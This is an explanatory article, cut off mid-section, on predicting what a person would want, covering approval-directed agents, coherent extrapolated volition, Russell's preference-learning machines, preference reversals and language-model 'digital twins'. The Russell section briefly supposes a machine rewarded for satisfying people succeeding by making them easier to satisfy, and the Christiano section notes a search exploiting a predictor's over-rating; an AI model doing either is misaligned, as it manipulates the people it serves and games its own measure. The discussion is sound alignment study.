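# How well an AI can predict what a person would want and how they would answer questions they were never asked

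## What is being predicted, and why AI alignment needs it

Preference prediction means trying to work out what a particular person would want, or how they would answer a question, when nobody has asked them. Relatives of unconscious patients make such predictions, as do people buying presents. Economists and computer scientists treat a preference as a ranking, in which someone prefers one option to another if they would rather have it. Preference prediction matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because several designs for a safe system include a part that predicts what someone would want in a situation they have never considered. Most experiments on that part date from 2024 to 2026 and use language models to answer questions in place of real people.

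Suppose Ana is on an eleven-hour flight with no internet connection, and an AI assistant is handling her email. Her cousin writes that their grandmother's house has to be empty by tonight, and that Ana can have the piano if she accepts before six. Otherwise a dealer will take it. Ana and the assistant have never discussed the piano. Not replying would turn the piano down, so the assistant has to decide for her.

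Her instructions and past choices are little help. She once told the assistant to turn down anything bulky, but she was thinking of a free exercise bike. Last spring she gave away a bookcase, and she has twice paid to repair her grandfather's watch, but these choices don't show whether she would treat a piano more like the bookcase or the watch. Whether she would accept is an unasked question, meaning that there is no record of her answer.

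Longer instructions would still leave things out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside the laboratory people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) makes a similar point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, using a sum. A person's utility, a number for how much they value an outcome x, is written as U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with one term for each human drive. Ten commandments capture at most ten terms, and "nothing bulky" captures about one. A system that optimises only the ten disregards U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ (the 245 is illustrative), and people object wherever the missing terms mattered.

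### Four things "what she would want" can mean

The assistant therefore has to predict. But "what would Ana want?" has at least four readings, and they need separate names:

1. The *present answer* is what she would say if someone asked her now.
2. The *situated choice* is what she would choose if she were actually in the situation.
3. The *informed wish* is what she would want after reflection, with the relevant facts in hand.
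4. *Satisfaction* is what would in fact satisfy her once she had it.

If Ana were asked on the plane whether she wants her grandmother's piano, she would say no, because her flat is small and she doesn't play. If she were asked in her grandmother's front room at half past five, with the dealer's van outside, she would say yes. If she had a quiet week to think, and knew that the soundboard is cracked and that a younger cousin who takes lessons has nothing to practise on, she would want the cousin to have it. Yet if the piano did arrive in her flat, she would be playing by spring and glad of it for years. An assistant that accepts the piano on her behalf matches her situated choice and her satisfaction, but it contradicts her present answer and misses her informed wish, which a plain yes or no could not express.

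Easier examples hide these differences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists several ways to say what is wrong with giving him box A: Fred would be disappointed on opening it, he would later wish he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. All of these favour box B, and only the literal request favours A. They agree because Fred is missing only one fact, whereas no single fact would make Ana's four answers agree.

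The four also differ in how anyone could check a prediction. For the present answer, someone can ask Ana when she lands, though by then she has had time to think. Her situated choice can be observed only if the situation arises. To observe an informed wish, someone would have to give her the facts and the time, and decide how much of each is enough. Her satisfaction can be observed only for the option she got. The philosophical paper *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues against filling that last gap by asking the Ana without a piano how she feels about life with one. It holds that how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them, and that what counts is how they feel while leading it. Her opinion from the plane may still help to forecast her later feelings, but on this view it doesn't override them.

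### Approval-directed agents

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an AI agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates R(a), the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], which is the average over Arthur's uncertainty about R(a).

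Hugh rates actions only hypothetically, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and can "spend" hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. But Hugh's judgment limits how well Arthur can act, because Arthur takes an action only if it also looks good to Hugh. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Christiano suggests that if a system could assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language, one could simply ask it how highly Hugh would rate each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The quantity to predict is a *hypothetical answer*, the one a person would give if asked under stated conditions.

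An AI needs to account for a person's less likely answers as well as the most likely one. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and assumes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to penalize a disastrous crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a fatal one 0, and staying put 0.995 in either case. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying now has 0.995, so Arthur stays. If a predictor reported only Hugh's most likely ratings, it would leave out the 1% chance that he rates crossing 0, and Arthur would cross.

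This design needs a target between the present answer and the informed wish. Christiano keeps the reflection short because very long thought might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation, while "a few hours" at his own desk stays close to ordinary life and is easier to predict. But in the Arbital post, the hypothetical Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and very long periods of time. Each of these makes him a better judge but makes predictions about him harder to check against the real Hugh. Christiano's partial answer is that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur has predicted him correctly, so that Arthur also asks when the prediction is wrong. This matters because a search for the action with the highest predicted rating can find one that the predictor has mistakenly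 rated too highly.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal moves much further from the person as they are now. The system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This is about the most demanding version of the informed wish anyone has proposed, and it can overrule a person's situated choice. In one of his cases, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's motive is actually hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

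He names three quantities that limit such extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, when the extrapolation could produce several different wishes. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, at medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Ana's wish to pass the piano to her younger cousin is at short distance, because she would agree after one phone call.

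Yudkowsky thinks one person should extrapolate another's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running each other's lives. Yudkowsky allows the AI to extrapolate further, but he thinks distance and spread should weaken a prediction of the form "do this" much faster than one of the form "don't do that". When spread and muddle grow too large, an early system of this kind should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

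Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two purposes, a starting procedure for finding out what people want and a description of a nice place to live. He also gave less importance to some of his rules about how much agreement different actions should require. Despite the word "coherent", he does not assume that a person's extrapolated wishes are coherent, as he explains in a remark on the LessWrong page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He says the system should act only on the parts that are coherent and keep options open elsewhere. Critics doubt that reflection leads a person to any single conclusion, and some people may have no settled answer to begin with.

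### Russell's machines that learn preferences

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate evidence about them is human behaviour. Russell wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary, and to treat these predictions as highly uncertain. He says this in a passage that Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, in reply to readers, who often took the principles as a plan to install one set of values in every machine. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, describes the thought experiment behind this idea, in which someone watches films of their possible future lives from start to finish and picks one. The same reader objects that nobody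 could take in so many lives and no computer could compare them in full detail, so someone has to decide what the films leave out.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes a machine learning a person's preferences in two stages. It first uses books and other records to form a prior, a starting estimate of what people tend to want. It then refines that estimate through contact with the individual. For example, it might learn that the person is vegan, then that they voted for Trump, and have to fit both facts into one model.

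The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which the machine can act, defer to the human, or do nothing. Suppose the assistant puts a 60% chance on the piano being worth +10 to Ana and a 40% chance on −10. Accepting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant can ask and Ana knows what she wants, she accepts only if the piano is worth +10, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The advantage shrinks if she chooses badly. She can't choose while she is on the plane, but Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites a finding that a machine with no knowledge of someone's preferences will still take actions that widen their options. For example, the assistant could offer to pay for a night's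 storage.

Russell wants to predict which whole lives people would prefer if they were informed, but his evidence is mostly choices they make in particular situations, in a hurry and with incomplete information. Inferring those preferences from such choices is a large part of the problem. He doesn't use satisfaction as the target instead, because a machine rewarded for satisfying people could succeed by making them easier to satisfy. He thinks social media algorithms already do something close to this, since they learn to select content that makes users' clicks more predictable.

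### How researchers test a prediction

The recent experiments use language models. A language model is a program that, given some text, computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It writes by adding one fragment at a time. To make it answer as Ana, researchers can prompt it with a persona, which means putting a description of her (age, job, an interview, earlier answers) before the question and letting the model continue from there. Or they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, which prompting does not. Christiano gives a small example of the training approach from his own programming. When he had to choose between two methods in a piece of code, he could have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict what he would say about the rest.

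Some hope that a prompt alone could align an AI. Oleg Trott's post *Alignment* proposes giving a very good language model the goal of doing what a named person would have wanted after careful thought. A commenter objected that a model trained only to continue internet text will produce whatever usually follows such words on the internet, which may be fiction. The objection is about models without fine-tuning, but part of it applies to any persona prompt, because text that plausibly follows a description of Ana may not be what Ana would say.

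A held-out test can measure how well a model predicts a person's answers. Researchers collect, say, a hundred answers from Ana, give the model eighty, and compare its predictions with the other twenty. The test can only score predictions against what somebody recorded, which is usually a present answer and sometimes a real choice or a report of satisfaction with an option the person actually got. Nobody has a record of what Ana would want if she knew everything relevant and had thought it through. Good scores are therefore fairly direct evidence about the modest version of Christiano's agent, but only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's proposal or Russell's films.

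Reports of these tests often use two statistics. Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and real answers rise and fall together on a straight line. The share of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average answer every time. The two can differ widely. If three people answer 2, 4 and 6, and a model predicts 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1. But the model's squared errors add up to 12, while guessing the average, 4, for everyone gives 8, so the share of variance explained is 1 − 12/8 = −0.5, which means the model did worse than guessing the average. If researchers first rescale the predictions to fit the answers as well as a straight line can, the share becomes r². A correlation of 0.2 then explains 4% of the variance, and one of 0.5 explains 25%.

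## Whether there is an answer to predict

The answers that researchers hold out to test a prediction may not have existed before they asked the questions. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* opens with a story from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic sides with the third because he thinks people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, Ana may have no answer about the piano until someone asks her, and an AI's prediction of her reply may depend on how it imagines someone asking the question.

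### Preference reversals

In the classic study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

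Someone who prefers a safe bet to a long shot should price the safe bet higher. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. 83% never made the opposite reversal. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they later reversed. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

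These bets were imaginary, so they ran a smaller version with 14 students, a roulette wheel and real payouts. Before taking the final prices, the experimenter reminded each student of their earlier choices and prices. The students still priced the long shot higher after 56% of their safe choices, and priced the safe bet higher after 11% of their long-shot choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. For one pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

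Economists tried hard to get rid of preference reversals. According to Slovic, Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible faults in the experiments and found that reversals persisted after every correction. Later experimenters eliminated reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The experiments don't show whether those traders discovered what they had wanted all along or learned to give consistent answers because inconsistent ones cost them money.

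Constructed preferences can still be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals, and most students behaved as the two researchers expected. A predictor that knows whether Ana will be choosing or naming a price could do well on both questions, but if her replies conflict, it couldn't determine which one is her preference. The problem may be milder for pianos than for bets, since reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two.

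### Wording, order and empty answers

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect other ways a question shapes its answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent figure for how many die. Survey answers shift with the wording and order of the questions. People also often value something more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking is itself an intervention. If Ana's cousin had asked her last month whether she might like the piano some day, casually saying yes could have made her want it.

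People sometimes answer a question even though they have no opinion on it, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the human ratings that developers use to train language models. One rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the greeting scores non-attitudes, because there is little in a greeting to have an opinion about. They call the Kanye scores a constructed preference, because the same person can find a neutral reply balanced one day and evasive the next.

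Of 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, 25 were classified as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The cases were picked for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common either is overall. In a second set of ratings, on how harmful a request to a chatbot was, 16.7% of the scores for pairs with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Careless clicking could produce a gap like that, but some raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

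### The kidney study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people have settled answers to a moral question about life and death. It asked them which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, their drinking before diagnosis, their past violent crimes and their time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 comparisons per session over three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons came back twice in every session, in shuffled layouts so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed all the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

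For each repeated comparison, the researchers noted which patient a participant chose most often and counted how often the participant chose the other one. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison. Random guessing over six showings would give about 34% rather than 50%, because whichever patient was chosen more often counts as the majority answer. Participants were therefore much more consistent than random guessing, but on the hardest comparisons they departed from their majority answer more than half as often as a guesser would.

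Participants changed their answers least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and more when some features favoured one patient and some the other. Those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, which fits difficulty choosing between closely matched patients better than inattention.

The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for the same random patients. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation with time was weak (−0.12). When the researchers split the participants at the median on both measures, 147 people had relatively stable answers and models, and 153 were relatively unstable on both. A neural network trained on one person's choices and tested on that person's held-out choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable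 group. In that group, a model trained on one session's answers also tended to become less accurate over the following sessions, and the decline was clear in three of the four cases tested.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models. People answered 68 survey questions twice, and their digital twins (language models given each person's data) answered the same questions. The twins tended to predict worse on questions that people answered less consistently, with a correlation of 0.62.

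Some of the change in the kidney study may have been moral progress by the participants' own standards. Many people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, either because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness but follow those that came from working out what mattered. The choices alone don't show which happened. It is generally hard to tell wants from mistakes when learning from behaviour, and here the problem arises even though the question stayed the same. The study also lasted at most two weeks, so it doesn't show how much people's views drift over years.

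### Saying, doing and feeling

These answers did not affect which patients received kidneys. When a choice is hypothetical, people often say something different from what they would do, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) pooled 28 studies that each used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher. If Ana were typical and said she would pay $270 to have the piano moved, she would actually pay about $200.

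What people choose may not be what will satisfy them most. Many economists assume it is, many psychologists doubt it, and Vohs (2018) puts actual behaviour somewhere in between. In *Immune Neglect*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a large difference. Among former assistant professors who had been through the decision, the difference in reported happiness was much smaller, and those denied tenure were a good deal happier than the forecasts implied.

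People's forecasts of how they will feel still carry some information. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling (2012) reanalysed earlier studies to see whether people who expected to feel worse than others actually did. The average correlation between forecast and feeling was 0.28, so a linear prediction from the forecasts would explain about 8% of the variance in how people felt.

A model could therefore predict perfectly what Ana would say about the piano and still be wrong about what she would choose in the actual situation or how satisfied she would be, though each of these may be definite. The reversals and the shifting kidney choices raise a harder problem, because the answer varies even when the model is predicting the same thing.

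### Would she or wouldn't she?

Suppose Ana is so evenly torn about the piano that her answer could depend on small things, such as whether she has slept or whether the message says "the piano" or "Grandma's piano". Nobody asks her. Is it true that she would have said yes if the assistant had asked her at noon?

Philosophers usually analyse such sentences using possible worlds, complete ways things could have gone. They consider a world where the assistant asks but as little else as possible differs from the actual world, and check what Ana says there. Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) assumes that there is always a single closest world like this. Ana either says yes in that world or she doesn't, so either "she would say yes" or "she would not say yes" must be true.

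In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis allows two possible worlds to be equally close to the actual one. A world where the message reads "the piano" and one where it reads "Grandma's piano" may be tied in this way, and Ana may decline in the first and accept in the second. For Lewis, "she would say yes" is true only if she says yes in all the closest worlds. With a tie like this, it is false that she would say yes and false that she would decline, though it is true that she would do one or the other.

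Lewis admitted that this sounds like a contradiction, but the way people use "might" supports his view. If Ana might say yes and might say no, it seems wrong to say that she *would* say yes. Stalnaker later answered that "might" here usually expresses the speaker's ignorance. He also accepted that sometimes nothing settles which world is closest. It is then indeterminate which of the two sentences is true, though one of them must be. So in a real tie, neither philosopher gives the assistant a definite answer to find. They also agree about easy cases, such as when Ana would refuse to give the dealer her passport in every world close to this one.

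The dispute changes what a probability means. On Stalnaker's view, the assistant can be 60% confident that Ana would say yes. On Lewis's view, an assistant that knows about the tie should regard "she would say yes" as false, and say instead that if someone asked her, there would be a 60% chance of a yes. The same problem arises for Christiano's approval-directed agent, because there may be no single rating that Hugh would give an action. A designer can reduce the number of ties by specifying the exact wording, the hour and the length of the deliberation. If Ana's choice isn't partly a matter of chance, enough detail would remove them all. But another designer might choose different details and get the opposite answer.

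People can also be torn because they have no way to compare their options, rather than because the options are nearly tied. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that putting a person's values on a single numerical scale neglects the possibility that some of them can't be measured against each other. Offering a little money helps to distinguish the two cases. If Ana were exactly balanced, an extra $20 towards the movers should make her accept. If she has no way of weighing her grandmother's memory against space in her flat, she may be just as torn with the extra $20.

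### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people's preferences are contradictory and mostly not in their minds at any given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences* he suggests defining them through brief interventions. For example, a friend's question or an email might lead the person to picture a situation and judge, aloud or silently, that one version of it is better than another. The intervention has to be short and the first in its period (a week, say), so that the AI learns about the person's values with little chance to change them.

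A one-step hypothetical is a question about an issue the person has never considered. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. He calls it the first tentative step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, because it concerns what the person would think on meeting something new, without making them cleverer or better informed. The AI couldn't ask anyone millions of these questions, so it would have to estimate the reactions.

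A commenter objected that the question may force a choice where there was no preference. Someone might give a random answer about the Neanderthals, then stick to it to be consistent and find reasons for it later. Armstrong answered "a bit of both" to whether the method reveals preferences or creates them. He expects reactions to new issues to contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, more than reactions to familiar ones do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. He also replied that later rationalising doesn't matter, since nobody would actually carry out all these interventions.

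That last reply deals with only half of the objection. If the AI only imagines asking Ana, she has no answer to defend afterwards. But her imagined first reaction could still be arbitrary, in which case the AI has estimated something that the imagined question produced.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, illustrates how a person's answers might contradict each other. He imagines asking someone many times what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the description truthfully adds that the violin is handmade. An AI could use the plain average, give more weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them, or decide that the morning answers best reflect who the person is. It would also need to know whether the person's liking for handmade things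 was deep or passing.

Armstrong says that in practice the AI could ask only once or twice before its questions changed how the person felt about the violin and tainted the later answers. A reader replied that the later answers might be better, since people usually trust an opinion more after thinking about it. A first reaction, unaffected by earlier questions, is good evidence if the AI is trying to predict what the person would say now, but poor evidence if it is trying to predict what they would want once informed.

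### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

In *Goodhart*, the last post in a series on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it), Charlie Steiner argues that a human being is a physical system, and that several different accounts of what the person wants can fit it equally well. Even complete knowledge of someone's brain might leave more than one account, with no further fact to make one of them the true one. So he thinks an AI that learns human values should stop looking for the true account and instead learn how people want to be modelled, including how they would like it to handle their contradictions.

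The assistant can use what people say about which of their reactions to trust. Ana might say that she makes bad decisions in emotional situations and would rather be judged by what she thinks after a night's sleep. Her reaction in her grandmother's front room would then count for less. Someone else might say that they only know what they care about when they are about to lose it, and their reaction in the moment would count for more.

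But her view about how to be modelled could also shift with the wording of the question. The AI needs some model of her to learn that view, and two reasonable starting models might lead it to different conclusions. Steiner admits that his approach is self-referential and finds this acceptable, though he lists how to draw out such higher-order preferences among his unsolved problems. The circularity matters most when people are torn. It does limited harm when all the reasonable starting points lead to the same action, as they would with the passport.

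Steiner also suggests that the AI be cautious and avoid pushing the world into conditions so strange that the notion of human preferences no longer makes sense. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want AI to invent new technologies. But an unasked question can also be about something ordinary, such as Ana's question about a piano.

### Predicting a spread of answers

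The most natural repair is to give up on a single answer and predict a distribution, meaning how often Ana would say yes across different wordings and occasions. If c stands for one set of conditions, w(c) for the weight it gets and P(yes | c) for the chance of a yes under it, the prediction is

P(yes) = Σ w(c) × P(yes | c).

Predicting chances under stated conditions avoids several problems. It makes sense whether Stalnaker or Lewis is right. A predictor can treat choosing bets and pricing them as two conditions and predict both correctly. It also distinguishes the passport case, where there is almost no chance of a yes under any conditions, from the piano case. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it is often right to call this a weak preference for A and train a model on it.

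They add that the same 75% could come from two other sources. The person may have no preference at all, as with the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100, or their answers may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. The distribution alone doesn't distinguish these from a real leaning. Someone would have to vary the wording and the order separately and check whether the answers changed for reasons the person would stand by.

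It is also hard to estimate the distribution of one person's answers by asking repeatedly, because people remember what they said. Researchers can instead run a language model several times with the same persona and measure the spread of its answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave identical answers across three runs 57.9% of the time on average. Variation between runs made up 5.3% of the model's total variance on a question about personal responsibility for climate change, but 35.5% on one about interest in politics. These figures measure variation in the model, and we can't assume that Ana would waver on the same questions or to the same degree unless someone has checked the model's spread against people who answered repeatedly.

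Suppose the assistant knew exactly how likely Ana would be to accept the piano in each setting: 10% if asked on the plane, 50% in a phone call, and 90% in her grandmother's front room. If the three settings are weighted equally, the overall chance of a yes is 50%. If the front room gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, it is 66%, and if the plane gets the 0.6 instead, it is 34%. The cousin needs a yes or a no before six, and the answer she gets depends on the weights, which no amount of data about Ana's answers can supply. Ana's own wishes about how to be modelled might supply them, if she has any that are stable.

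Even if we agree on how much weight each occasion gets, we still have to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose she would mildly want the piano on 60% of occasions, at +2 on some scale of strength, and strongly not want it on the other 40%, at −10. The assistant should accept if it goes by the majority but decline if it goes by the average, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. The average seems fairer because it takes into account how much she would mind, but it needs a scale on which the strength of a wish means the same thing on every occasion. In the betting experiments, even the order in which people ranked two options changed with how they had to express their preference.

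Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For an assistant, one standard might be not to let a dealer take a family heirloom until its owner can be reached. The assistant could then decide what to do with the piano without assigning any weights, and it would make the same decision for an owner who turned out not to want the piano.

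## How language models are made to answer as a particular person

To make a digital twin of a person, researchers collect data on them, then put it in a language model's prompt or fine-tune the model on it. In most studies, every twin is the same model with a different person's data in the prompt. The researchers then test each twin on questions the person has answered but whose answers were left out of the data.

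### Twins built from questionnaires

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the twins in *Twin-2K-500* from long questionnaires. Early in 2025 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Of these, 2,058 finished all four rounds, taking almost two and a half hours on average. The first three rounds contained 500 questions: 14 about demographics, 279 about personality, 85 testing reasoning and knowledge, 34 about economic preferences such as patience, 48 from well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and 40 offering a product at a price. Two weeks later, the fourth round repeated the 88 questions about judgment and products.

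The researchers held out those 88 questions and sorted each person's data into three files: a persona with the other 412 questions and answers, the real answers to the held-out questions, and the answers from the fourth round, when those questions were asked again. A program turned the persona into plain text and put it in the prompt with the held-out questions. It then converted the model's replies into the survey's number codes and compared them with the person's real answers.

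On a yes-or-no question, a prediction scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. On a scale, a near miss earns partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / (highest option − lowest option).

If Ana picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin picks 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the twins averaged 71.7%. When the participants answered the same questions again, their answers scored 81.7% against their first ones, so the twins reached about 88% of the participants' consistency. However, partial credit raises these scores, and even random answers score 59.2%, or 72% of the participants' consistency. The twins beat random answers by 12.5 percentage points, a little over half the participants' margin of 22.5 points.

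Toubia and colleagues tried twelve versions of the procedure, using GPT-4.1-mini, the larger GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed the format of the record, replaced it with a summary, told the model to reason before answering, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 examples. All twelve scored between 67.9% and 71.9%, so the details of the prompt made little difference.

### Twins built from interviews

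Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used spoken interviews instead. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours in a voice interview with an AI. The script came from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and started by asking for the person's life story. After each reply, GPT-4o either wrote a follow-up question or moved on. For example, it moved on if someone answered a question about their job with "I am a dentist", but if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails they had liked. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

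The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The first analysis used GPT-4o. According to Toubia and colleagues' summary, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the twins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Given only a person's demographics, the new twins got 60.4% of the survey answers right. Adding the interview raised this to 69.4%, adding the person's other questionnaire answers instead raised it to 69.3%, and adding both raised it to 72.8%. The participants' own consistency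 was 79.5%.

The interview twins therefore reach about 87% of the participants' consistency, close to the old figure for GPT-4o. The twins that had only demographics reach 76%, so a model can achieve most of the headline percentage without an interview. Interview and questionnaire data together close almost two thirds of the gap between the demographic twins and the participants' own consistency.

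In the interviews, participants state the answer to about one survey question in ten, usually while talking about something else, so the twin only has to find it. What they say gives grounds for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no job, and so no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the twin presumably has to rely on what similar people tend to say. To avoid making the test too easy, the researchers compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview.

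Twins with both interview and questionnaire data also predicted personality better than guessing the average for everyone. On a scale from 1 to 5, their predictions of a person's trait scores were off by 0.47 points. Guessing the average was off by 0.65, the same as demographic twins. Participants' own scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30.

The twins did worse on the economic games. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. The twins' errors ran from 0.27 to 0.29 whatever data they had, so even a two-hour interview did not help them predict what people would do. The participants' own retest error was 0.21. These games were the part of the study closest to predicting a choice in a real situation, because real money was at stake.

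The researchers share the survey answers with other academics but keep the interviews private because they are hard to anonymise, so outsiders can check only part of this work. Park and two co-authors have founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, though the study's design, data collection and first analysis came before the company.

Interviews and long questionnaires are expensive, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins from existing panel surveys, which repeatedly ask the same people about topics such as work, family and how they spend their time. It describes every twin as a lossy representation because no set of data fully captures a person.

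### New questions for the same people

Well-known surveys and experiments are a doubtful test of a language model, because its training data may have included them and their usual results. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 further studies, many of them new, with people who had already taken part in Twin-2K-500. The team included Toubia and others who built the original dataset. They preregistered the studies, publicly recording what they would measure before they collected the data. The studies involved 1,784 people in total and covered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job or share a particular news article.

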